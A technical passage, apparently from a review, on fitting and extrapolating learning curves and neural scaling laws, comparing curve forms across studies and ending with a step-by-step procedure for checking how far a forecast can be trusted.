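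Nguyen (2022, *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model*) found the stored fits inadequate for certain curves and refitted them using the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, with starting points chosen by Kim's clustering method. Nguyen then scored sixteen candidates, including a flat line, on anchors beyond those used in the fit. POW4 now had the best average rank, significantly ahead of every other form.

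The two theses score the forms differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fitting. But the change in POW4's position is what one would expect if its stored fits had often failed, which can easily happen when a curve is nearly exponential.

Nguyen's average errors also show how much the fitting can matter. Nguyen rescaled every curve to lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.2 means the forecast missed by about a fifth of the curve's range. The classification results come from LCDB. For regression, where the learner predicts a number, Nguyen trained five learners on ten datasets and ran each fit from 500 random starting points.

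| Form | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Last measured value | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| ILOG2 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| MMF4 | 0.244 | 0.313 |
| EXP4 | 0.250 | 0.334 |
| WBL4 | 0.258 | 0.270 |
| POW4 | 0.259 | 0.333 |
| EXPD3 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| LOG2 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| POW3 | 0.305 | 0.333 |
| POW2 | 0.311 | 0.253 |
| EXP3 | 0.312 | 0.306 |

EXPD3 and EXP3 are the same curve with different parameters, yet their classification errors differ by 0.027, while those of POW3 and EXP3 differ by only 0.007. For regression, WBL4 and EXP4, another such pair, differ by 0.064, more than most neighbouring forms in the table. The standard errors for classification are only about 0.002, so the classification differences would be statistically significant. But these differences reflect how the fits turned out, and give no reason to think that one shape is closer to the truth.

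ILOG2 is rarely used but does surprisingly well. On classification, it ties with MMF4 for the lowest average error among the fitted curves, with half as many parameters, and does much better than POW3 and EXP3. Its fit is a linear regression with a single solution, so it seldom produces a wild forecast. This agrees with the earlier calculation that POW3's sensitivity to noise can cause more error than ILOG2's wrong shape. POW2 also has just two parameters, which probably explains its low error on regression tasks.

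### The last measured value as a rival

In both columns of Nguyen's table, the method with the lowest average error fits no curve. It takes the error at the largest measured anchor and predicts the same error at every larger size. This method was also the most accurate in most individual tests, and it had the best average rank when the fit could use anchors up to 80% of the training data.

Across all tests, POW4 had a better average rank than the flat line, even though its average error was 0.055 higher. Nguyen attributes this discrepancy to outliers. A fitted curve can go badly wrong when it extrapolates, while the flat line always predicts a value the learning curve has already taken. One bad forecast lowers a form's rank by only a few places but can dominate its average error. Nguyen had already removed the worst 1.3% of classification fits, those with missing, infinite or enormous errors,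 which should have helped the fitted forms.

The best-ranked form also depends on the learner. For linear and quadratic discriminant analysis and one version of naive Bayes, the flat line had the best average rank. These simple models need few examples to come close to their limits, so there is often little improvement left to forecast.

Kielhöfer (2024), in *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*, also used LCDB but came to a more favourable view of curve fitting by separating two uses of a forecast. Starting with the measurement at 16 examples, Kielhöfer added one anchor at a time and forecast the accuracy at every larger anchor up to 4,096, using either MMF4 or the last measured value.

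MMF4 predicted the accuracy itself better on average, by up to about 4 percentage points when few anchors were available. It did worse on curves where accuracy drops at first and recovers later, because it extrapolated the initial drop.

Kielhöfer's results differ from Nguyen's partly because the two studies fitted and scored the curves differently. Kielhöfer gave each anchor as much weight as all the smaller ones together, so the fit followed the end of the curve closely, and measured errors in plain accuracy. Nguyen rescaled the curves, so one that improves by 1 point counts as much as one that improves by 40. On nearly flat curves, it is hard to predict better than by repeating the last observed value, and noise takes up much of the rescaled range.

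Choosing the better of two learners by their last measured values gave fewer wrong choices than MMF4 for around 75% of the pairs of learners, no matter how many anchors were available. Choosing by the last value amounts to predicting that the two learning curves will not cross. MMF4 chooses differently only when its fitted curves cross, and that choice is right only if the real curves cross too. To beat the last value, more than half of the crossings MMF4 predicts must therefore be real. On average, evidently no more than half were, even though real crossings are common. With only the smallest anchors measured, more than 30% of the choices based on the last value were wrong at 4,096 examples.

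Kielhöfer also tested a method by Leite and Brazdil that uses other datasets. It finds the four datasets where the same learner's early curve was most similar, rescales those curves to match the new one, and averages their values at the target size. This predicted better than both MMF4 and the last value when the largest measured anchor was less than about a fifth to a tenth of the target size, but it lost its advantage for shorter extrapolations. With a single measurement at 16 examples, its forecasts of the accuracy at 4,096 were off by about 10 points on average. So for long extrapolations, curves from similar problems helped more than a better formula, at least for these standard learners on fairly small datasets.

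### Large neural networks

Studies of large networks have relied on power laws and have compared them with other forms much less often. Viering and Loog consider power laws no more than a good candidate for these networks so far. They point out that Hestness and colleagues did not compare their power laws with any other form or measure how well they fit. Later studies have at least tested their forecasts on the largest training runs, which they left out of the fit.

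Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained models that learn from pairs of images and captions. They compared CLIP, which learns to match each image with its caption, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They used 15 model sizes and 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion pairs. For each amount of computation they kept the model with the lowest error and fitted

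error = E + A·(C + B)^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation. This is POW4, and they use the same form for error against the number of training pairs. The shift B allows the curve to flatten at very small scales, where a model can do little more than guess. They fitted the curve only to runs below a threshold of computation and calculated its mean squared error on the runs above it. As they raised the threshold and added points, the error on the held-out runs fell.

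They also made two forecasts for 12.8 billion pairs, about four times their largest amount of data. For CLIP, they forecast 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An existing model of that size had scored 79.2%. For MaMMUT, they forecast 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, and then trained the model, which scored 80.3%.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the miss to repeated data. Their dataset has only 1.4 billion pairs, so the model was trained on each one about nine times, while the forecast assumes new data. But the CLIP model was trained on the same data just as many times and fell only 0.4 points short, compared with 1.7 for MaMMUT. For this explanation to hold, repetition would have to harm MaMMUT much more. The intervals also assume that POW4 is the right form, so they cover uncertainty about its parameters but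 not the possibility that the curve bends differently beyond the data.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) compared several forms on held-out scales. Their forms predict error from several quantities at once, such as the numbers of training examples, parameters and training steps. Along any one of these quantities, their curve is a power law whose exponent can change smoothly at one or more breaks, with added constants for the best and worst possible performance and terms that let error rise again through overfitting.

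Caballero and colleagues fitted each form to the smaller runs and measured the error of its predictions for larger runs on a log scale. The full form was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Two simpler formulas from earlier work on language models, both sums of power laws, were not the best on any task. On the ImageNet task where three quantities varied together, the paper scored only one of the two simpler formulas, the one that allows for repeated training data. Its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.29 on average, compared with less than 2% for the full form.

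The comparison with older formulas is somewhat lopsided because those formulas describe how a language model's loss depends on its size and data. They also set no upper limit on an error rate, which matters when a small model gets nearly every image wrong. A fairer comparison is with three versions of the new form that lack some of its constants and added terms. Caballero and colleagues prove that, given enough breaks, all these versions can approximate the same curves equally well. The full form still extrapolated best on most tasks, so its advantage must come from how its terms are combined. Kadie had reached a similar conclusion thirty years earlier with C4.5 and a few hundred medical and agricultural cases.

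The full form has far more parameters than POW3 or POW4, but it does not always need many measurements. On an artificial task, Caballero and colleagues varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and reported accurate extrapolation from a small number of points. They found, however, that the form can extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points are close enough to it. Their tests do not show how EXP3 or ILOG2 would have done on the same data.

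### Choosing a form by prequential error

As far as their methods are described above, none of these studies picked a form by its prequential error, though several came close. Brumen and colleagues refitted each form as the curve grew, but only at quarter points, and they included the fitted points in the score. Kielhöfer's experiment contains every one-step forecast from 23 to 4,096 examples, so the errors could easily have been summed for each curve. Kielhöfer instead averaged them over datasets to find which method works best in general.

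The closest procedure is the one Caballero and colleagues use to choose the number of breaks in their curve. They set aside some of the fitted runs for validation, chosen so that no remaining run exceeds a validation run on every quantity at once. They pick the number of breaks with the lowest validation error, then refit with the validation runs included. When training-set size is the only quantity, this means holding out the largest anchors. Like prequential evaluation, the procedure selects the complexity of a form by forecasting from smaller sizes to larger ones, but it uses a single split instead of a series.

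These studies therefore leave open whether prequential selection would lead to better forecasts. This would be easy to test because LCDB already holds thousands of measured curves. For each one, a researcher could choose a form from the smaller anchors in several ways (lowest sum of squares, AICc, lowest prequential error, best forecast of the largest anchors) and then compare the forecasts at a size 10 or 50 times larger. The candidates should include the last measured value as a forecast. Each form should also be fitted from enough starting points that two versions of the same curve get the same score.

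## When an extrapolation can be trusted

Even the form that predicts best on average can give a poor forecast in a particular case, such as for ten times the data already collected. This can happen because very different curves fit the anchors about equally well, because the anchors stop long before the curve levels off, or because the curve departs from its earlier trend after the last anchor. The measurements give good evidence about the first two problems, but judging the third takes knowledge of the learner and of where the new data will come from.

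### Near-equal fits

Least squares returns one curve and gives no hint of how many others would have done almost as well. Take the seven errors that Pegler and colleagues measured for ResNet, between 50 and 313 spider pictures. POW3 fits them best with an exponent of about 0.37. The table shows the best curve at several exponents:

| Exponent α | SSE | Asymptote | Forecast for 3,130 images | Forecast for 31,300 images |
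|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (LOG2) | 0.151 | none | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.087 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.080 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

Moving the exponent to 0.25 or 0.5 raises the SSE by only about a tenth, but the asymptotes at those two exponents differ by 3.6 points. If the noise is independent and equal at every anchor, the standard 95% rule for seven anchors and three parameters accepts any exponent whose SSE is below 2.9 times the minimum. Every row of the table meets this condition, so the measurements are consistent with errors from under 7 to over 10 at an extrapolation factor of 10, and from under 3 to over 10 at a factor of 100.

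Mlodozeniec and Frei studied the same ambiguity in scaling laws, with computation on the horizontal axis instead of the number of examples. They generated ten artificial data points over a 10,000-fold range of computation, added 2% noise and fitted a power law with an asymptote, the same function as POW3. They found two curves whose misfit (the total penalty minimized in fitting) was within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest measured amount of computation, the computation needed to reach the same loss, according to the two curves, differed by a factor of 74.6.

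The difference in loss was much smaller. At that distance, every curve within 1% of the best gives a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, a twofold range. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss means a huge difference in computation. For the same reason, forecasting how much data will bring the error down to 9% is much harder than forecasting the error at ten times the data.

Even the twofold range misses the true loss. The ten points came from two power laws joined end to end, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33 and no asymptote. Continuing the second one to the same distance gives a loss of 0.045, far below every near-best curve. POW3 can fit the slowdown only by adding an asymptote, so it levels off too soon. A range built from near-equal fits of one formula reflects uncertainty about its parameters, but not about whether the formula is right.

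Mlodozeniec and Frei tested curve fitting on real data from four published sets of 81 to 149 language-model training runs each. Their formula had a constant and separate power-law terms for model size and amount of text. The standard procedure, which runs a local search from 3,125 starting points and keeps the best result, gave a misfit 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They then found other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one. At 300 times the measured range, these curves differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the computation they predicted for the same loss.

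Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, because more curves can fit the data as well as a mediocre standard fit does. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range. However, for the runs published with Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found the extreme curves by local search, so the true ranges can only be wider.

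### Bounding every near-best fit

A local search cannot prove that it has found the best curve, let alone all the curves that are nearly as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei solve this with branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. For POW3 it works like this:

1. Rewrite the formula as e(n) = c + g·r^s, where s = ln(n/n₁) and n₁ is the smallest anchor. Then g is the excess error at n₁, and r is exp(−α). Since s is never negative, raising c, g or r can only raise the curve at the anchors.
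2. Take a box of parameter values, meaning a range for each of c, g and r. Its lowest corner gives the lowest error that the box allows at each anchor, and its highest corner gives the highest. If a box allows 16% to 18% at an anchor with a measured error of 15%, every curve in the box misses that anchor by at least 1 point.
3. Add up the penalties for these unavoidable misses. No curve in the box can have a smaller misfit than this total.
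4. Discard the box if the total is worse than the best curve found so far. Otherwise cut the box in half along its widest side and examine both halves. Always continue with the box that has the lowest total.
5. Stop when the lowest remaining total is within a chosen tolerance of the best curve found. Within the ranges searched, no other curve can then be better by more than the tolerance.

A second search gives what Mlodozeniec and Frei call a prediction envelope, the full range of forecasts from near-best curves at one larger size. To find the top of the range, the search starts with the box that allows the highest forecast there. It discards boxes that cannot fit well enough and halves the undecided ones, until the box with the highest possible forecast contains only near-best curves. The highest corner of that box gives the top of the envelope, and a similar search for the lowest forecast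 gives the bottom. For the three-parameter law, finding each end took at most 45 seconds. For the five-parameter law, tight envelopes needed more computation than they had available.

The 1% tolerance is a choice, not a confidence level. For a least-squares fit with ten points and three parameters, the usual 95% rule would allow the SSE to rise by about 80%, so a 1% tolerance is far stricter than the noise justifies. The 74.6-fold gap arose even with this strict tolerance.

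For a single learning curve and POW3, scanning the exponent as in the ResNet table is a substitute that takes little compute. It keeps only the best asymptote and scale at each exponent, so the resulting range is slightly too narrow.

### Seeing the asymptote

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, increasing the amount of text in step with model size, and fitted power laws with an asymptote to the losses. When they repeated the fit with independent samples of runs, the curves agreed closely near the measured sizes, but their asymptotes varied widely. A long extrapolation ends up close to the asymptote, so comparing two models that way in effect means comparing their estimated asymptotes. Lourie and colleagues conclude that these estimates are not reliable until the measured losses begin to level off.

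A calculation for POW3 shows how far the anchors must reach. Assume that each anchor is twice the size of the last, and that the noise is small, independent and equal at every anchor. The standard error of the fitted asymptote is then the following multiple of the noise in one measurement:

| Anchors | Range covered | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 4.8 | 28 |
| 7 | 64-fold | 2.1 | 12 |
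| 10 | 512-fold | 1.0 | 4.7 |

With noise of 0.33 points and an exponent α of 0.2, the asymptote is uncertain by almost 4 points with seven anchors and by about 1.6 with ten. Widening the range of anchors helps more than repeating runs. At α = 0.5, going from five anchors to seven cuts the standard error by more than half, and matching that with the original five would take about five times as many runs at each.

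Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, one that applies a rescaling step called normalization before each block of computation and one that applies it after. When they let each design have its own asymptote, the second appeared to overtake the first at sizes beyond any they had trained. When they assumed a common asymptote, the first stayed ahead. They could not tell from the measured sizes which assumption was right. They preferred the first design because it did better over the measured range and was easier to tune, and neither reason depends on the extrapolation.

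### The extrapolation factor

Suppose the asymptote is known and POW3 matches the error at the largest anchor. If its exponent is too low by 0.05, it overestimates the excess error by 12% at an extrapolation factor of 10, 26% at 100 and 41% at 1,000. More generally, Zhao and Ren (2026) state in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty in the exponent adds to forecast uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the measured range, and that uncertainty in the asymptote adds to it further.

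Lourie and colleagues derive the rule from linear regression. With a known asymptote, POW3 is a straight line through the logarithms of the excess errors, and the forecast is a weighted sum of those logarithms. The weight of anchor j, for a forecast at log-size u*, is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S,

where K is the number of anchors, ū is their average log-size and S is the sum of the squared distances from that average. For four anchors that double in size, the weights for a forecast one doubling beyond the last are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At six doublings, a factor of 64, they are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. The smallest and largest anchors therefore matter most, and errors there grow with distance. If the excess error at the largest anchor comes out 10% too high by bad luck, the forecast for 64 times the data is 27% too high.

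When a curve is fitted to seven anchors, each twice the size of the last and measured with 5% noise in its excess error, the fitted excess has a standard error of 3.4% at the largest anchor. The standard error grows by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training-set size, reaching 6.3% at 10 times the largest anchor, 9.3% at 100 times and 12.4% at 1,000 times.

A wrong exponent changes the predicted excess error (the error above the asymptote) by a percentage, and that excess shrinks as the training set grows. For a learner with α = 0.5 and 2.5 points of excess at the largest anchor, an exponent that is 0.05 too low adds only 0.10 points of forecast error at 10 times the anchor's size and 0.03 at 1,000 times. An error in the asymptote doesn't shrink, so it dominates long forecasts for fast learners. For a slow learner with α = 0.1, the same exponent error adds 0.24 points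 at 10 times and 0.52 at 1,000 times, in addition to any error from the asymptote.

*Early Forecasting of Text Classification Accuracy and F-Measure with Active Learning* (Orth and Bloodgood, 2020) tested how much of a learning curve is needed to forecast the rest, by fitting LOG2 to the first part of curves from seven text collections. The forecasts improved sharply until the fit covered about 10% of the data, and only slowly after that. Decision trees were the easiest learner to forecast and neural networks the hardest. Forecasts fitted to the first 15% were off by about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average. That average covers all the later sizes, many of them close to the fitted part, so it probably understates the forecast error at the largest sizes.

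### Curves that change shape

A wide range of precise anchors doesn't help if the curve later turns upwards. Yan and colleagues searched the LCDB 1.1 curves for two faults. The first was a rise in error, measured as the largest rise between any two anchors. The second was an anchor whose error lies above the straight line joining a smaller and a larger anchor, so that the gains do not shrink steadily. They called a curve ill-behaved only if either fault was statistically significant over the 25 repetitions, after a correction for the thousands of comparisons.

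About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, against 8% when they ran the same tests on LCDB 1.0 with its coarser anchors. The tests can raise false alarms on up to 5% of curves. The rate depends heavily on the learner:

| Learner | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees in sequence) | 1.9% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% |
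| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 15.8% |
| Ridge classifier (a penalized linear model) | 17.0% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The error of linear discriminant analysis often falls, rises to a peak where the number of training examples n is close to the number of input features d, and then falls again. The peak occurs because the method inverts an estimate of the features' covariance matrix, which is nearly singular when n is close to d. With 400 features and anchors from 50 to 400, the error may therefore rise at the end, although more data would soon lower it. Anchors several times larger than d avoid the problem. Yan and colleagues probably undercounted these peaks, because their curves start at 16 examples and some of their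 datasets have fewer than 16 features.

A dip is worse for a forecaster because the error rises and does not recover within the measured range. Dips account for most of the faults of the sigmoid support vector machine. If the rise starts after the last anchor, the forecaster cannot detect it from the measurements.

Some neural-network curves drop suddenly, and a forecaster whose anchors all lie before the drop would conclude that the network had stopped learning. The networks' curves also have peaks at particular training-set sizes, which Yan and colleagues traced to how the software splits the training data into batches. When the last batch holds only one or a few examples, training becomes unstable. Rescaling every feature to the same mean and spread removed both the drops and the peaks. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, it reduced the share of ill-behaved neural-network curves from 29%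 to 7%.

Rescaling the features does not reliably reduce faults. For the ridge classifier, scaling every feature to the same range cut the fault rate from 17% to 4%, while giving every feature the same mean and spread had no effect. For a classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class average, scaling to the same range raised the rate from 8% to over 21%. Yan and colleagues ran all the learners with default settings, so we don't know whether tuning would remove the faults.

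Ill-behaved curves are also hard to fit. The average squared error of POW4 (computed on a log scale) was more than ten times as large on curves with a significant rise as on those without one. These errors come from the points used in the fit, so they don't measure how well POW4 forecasts such curves. If the rise occurs only at small sizes, a forecaster can drop the anchors up to the peak and fit the rest. If it occurs at the largest anchors and persists when training is repeated, no standard form gives a usable forecast.

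### The same data, tuning and metric

A fitted exponent and asymptote apply to one data source and one training method. Zhao and Ren point out that changing either can alter both numbers. Suppose specialists labelled the first 5,000 medical images and a contractor will label the next 50,000 less carefully. The extra wrong labels raise the asymptote, and a curve fitted to the first batch cannot account for them. Repeated data can have a similar effect, as Nezhurina and colleagues suspected.

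Selecting examples from a pool instead of sampling them at random can have the same effect as changing the data source. In active learning, the learner selects the examples that people label next, usually those that are hardest for it to classify. Orth and Bloodgood found that learning curves from active learning are harder to forecast than curves from random samples.

Tuning changes the shape of the curve when some sizes are tuned better than others. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings for each small language model and fitted a scaling law to the best losses. With four settings per size, no power law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Small models were more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9%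 of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Poor tuning therefore hurts the small sizes most, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic. With the weights for four anchors given above, an excess error that is 10% too high at the smallest anchor makes the forecast for 64 times the data 17% too low. Tuning only at the smallest size and reusing those settings makes the curve look too flat instead, because the larger models perform below their potential.

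Lourie and colleagues also estimate how much tuning each size needs. The expected gap between the best of M random settings and the true optimum shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. If 100 settings are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. They found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so small models need the most settings. They have not yet tested a full experiment planned this way.

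How far an extrapolation can be trusted also depends on the metric. F-measure, which combines the share of a category's members that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, is harder to forecast than accuracy. In Orth and Bloodgood's tests, forecasts missed by an average of about 13 points for F-measure and 2 for accuracy. One likely reason is that F-measure stays near zero for a rare category until the classifier begins to recognize it, and LOG2 cannot fit such a late rise.

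Scores on particular tasks can be even less regular. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that language models' scores improved predictably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks, although the underlying loss improved predictably. Where possible, it is safer to extrapolate a smooth loss and then work out the task score from it.

### Putting a range on the forecast

Bootstrapping repeated training runs gives a range for the forecast. In each round, the forecaster resamples the runs' errors with replacement at each anchor, averages them, refits the curve to the averages and records the forecast. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the forecasts form an interval. The optimizer has to find the best fit in every round, or the interval can be too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Besiroglu and colleagues found implausibly narrow intervals in Chinchilla, an influential scaling-law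 study, because the optimizer had stopped too early during the bootstrap.

Even a correct bootstrap leaves out errors that all the anchors share, such as those from the unrepresentative draws in Kadie's hearing data, and it assumes that the fitted form is right. There is little evidence on how often the intervals contain the actual result. Nezhurina and colleagues published two 95% intervals for larger models, and only one contained the result.

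Fitting several forms side by side shows some of the uncertainty about which formula is right. This approach has a better record, at least in the image-classification tests by Lucas and colleagues, but the forms must differ in shape. For ResNet at 3,130 images, the ILOG2 and POW3 forecasts are 9.0 and 9.1. Their agreement is weak evidence because the two forms are so alike over the measured range. EXP3's forecast of 10.9 adds more information. A fair range includes each form's near-best fits as well as its best one.

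A third approach uses other learning curves instead of a formula. *Learning Learning Curves* (Turan, Tax and colleagues, 2025) built a database of 11,240 curves from artificial problems. To extend a new curve, the method finds the 100 stored curves that start most like it, extracts their main patterns of variation and fits a combination of these patterns to the measured part. The fit has a closed-form solution, so it needs no starting guesses.

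Turan and colleagues forecast the error at 100 examples from the errors at the first 10, 25 or 50 training-set sizes. On classification problems, their method had average ranks of 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8 among six methods, ahead of MMF4 with 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0. But the test curves came from the same kinds of problem as the curves in the database. When the method used the 100 least similar curves instead, its average rank worsened to between 5.7 and 5.8, almost always last. Using the whole database without selecting similar curves had a similar effect. The method also gives a single forecast with no range.

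Adriaensen and colleagues trained a neural network on ten million artificial curves to predict a full probability distribution for later values. They designed it for curves against training steps, and it failed on curves with bends that were missing from its training examples. Cazacu's bachelor's thesis, *Extrapolating Learning Curves* (2025), trained the same kind of network on LCDB 1.1 and compared it with fitted formulas. Two of the formulas, POW4 and MMF4, did better overall, whether or not the network's training data included the learner or the dataset. The network came second when it was given only the first 10%, 30% or 50% of a curve. Cazacu scored only the middle of each distribution, so the experiment does not test whether the predicted ranges were too wide or too narrow.

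A forecaster can also use a database of learning curves to set the width of the prediction range. This means running the whole procedure on stored curves for the same learner, with the same spacing and extrapolation factor, and recording the misses. If nine out of ten were smaller than 2 points, then 2 points either way is a reasonable 90% range for a similar problem. This range accounts for bad fits, wrong forms and ill-behaved curves, but its accuracy depends on how similar the stored problems are to the new one.

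### A checking procedure

These checks need no training runs beyond the anchors. The ResNet errors illustrate each one.

1. Hold out the largest anchors before fitting anything. For ResNet, this means fitting the errors at 50, 75 and 100 images and setting aside the four at 150 to 313.

2. Forecast across a gap as wide as the one that matters. A forecast for ten times the data needs a test in which the held-out anchor is ten times larger than the largest fitted one. The ResNet anchors allow a factor of only 3.1, from 100 images to 313, so they can support a forecast for about 1,000 images but not for 3,130. The results at 313 images, where the measured error was 11.04, are:

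| Method | Forecast | Measured minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ILOG2 | 10.90 | +0.14 |
| POW3, with α at its lower limit of 0 | 9.98 | +1.06 |
| EXP3 | 9.67 | +1.37 |
| Last measured value | 12.69 | −1.65 |

3. Read the signs of the misses at all the held-out anchors. EXP3 misses by +0.62, +1.14, +1.05 and +1.37 at 150, 200, 250 and 313 images. It is too optimistic every time, and the misses tend to grow, which points to a wrong shape or a badly determined one. ILOG2 misses by +0.16, +0.32, 0.00 and +0.14, which is also slightly optimistic but with no trend.

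4. Reject impossible asymptotes. An asymptote cannot be negative, below the known share of wrong labels, or above an error already measured by more than the noise. POW3 with its exponent at zero has no asymptote, so the three small anchors contain no sign of levelling off. An impossible asymptote rules out long forecasts more firmly than short ones. ILOG2 had a negative asymptote for the invented classifier and still missed by less than half a point one doubling ahead. Some programs clip forecasts to the possible range, as Cazacu did, so it is worth looking at the unclipped values first.

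5. Compare each form with the last measured value. All three forms beat it for ResNet, though POW3 and EXP3 do so by little. If no form beats it across the gap, the best forecast is that the error will stay where it is.

6. Refit the surviving forms to all the anchors and report a range, together with the data source, tuning and metric it assumes. For ResNet at 1,000 images, ILOG2 and POW3 both give about 9.9. The near-best POW3 curves run from 8.8 to 10.7, and EXP3, kept as a pessimistic limit despite its poor test, gives 10.9. A fair statement is therefore "about 10, and probably between 9 and 11". At 3,130 images the same calculation gives 6.8 to 10.9, which says little more than that the error will probably be lower than it is now.
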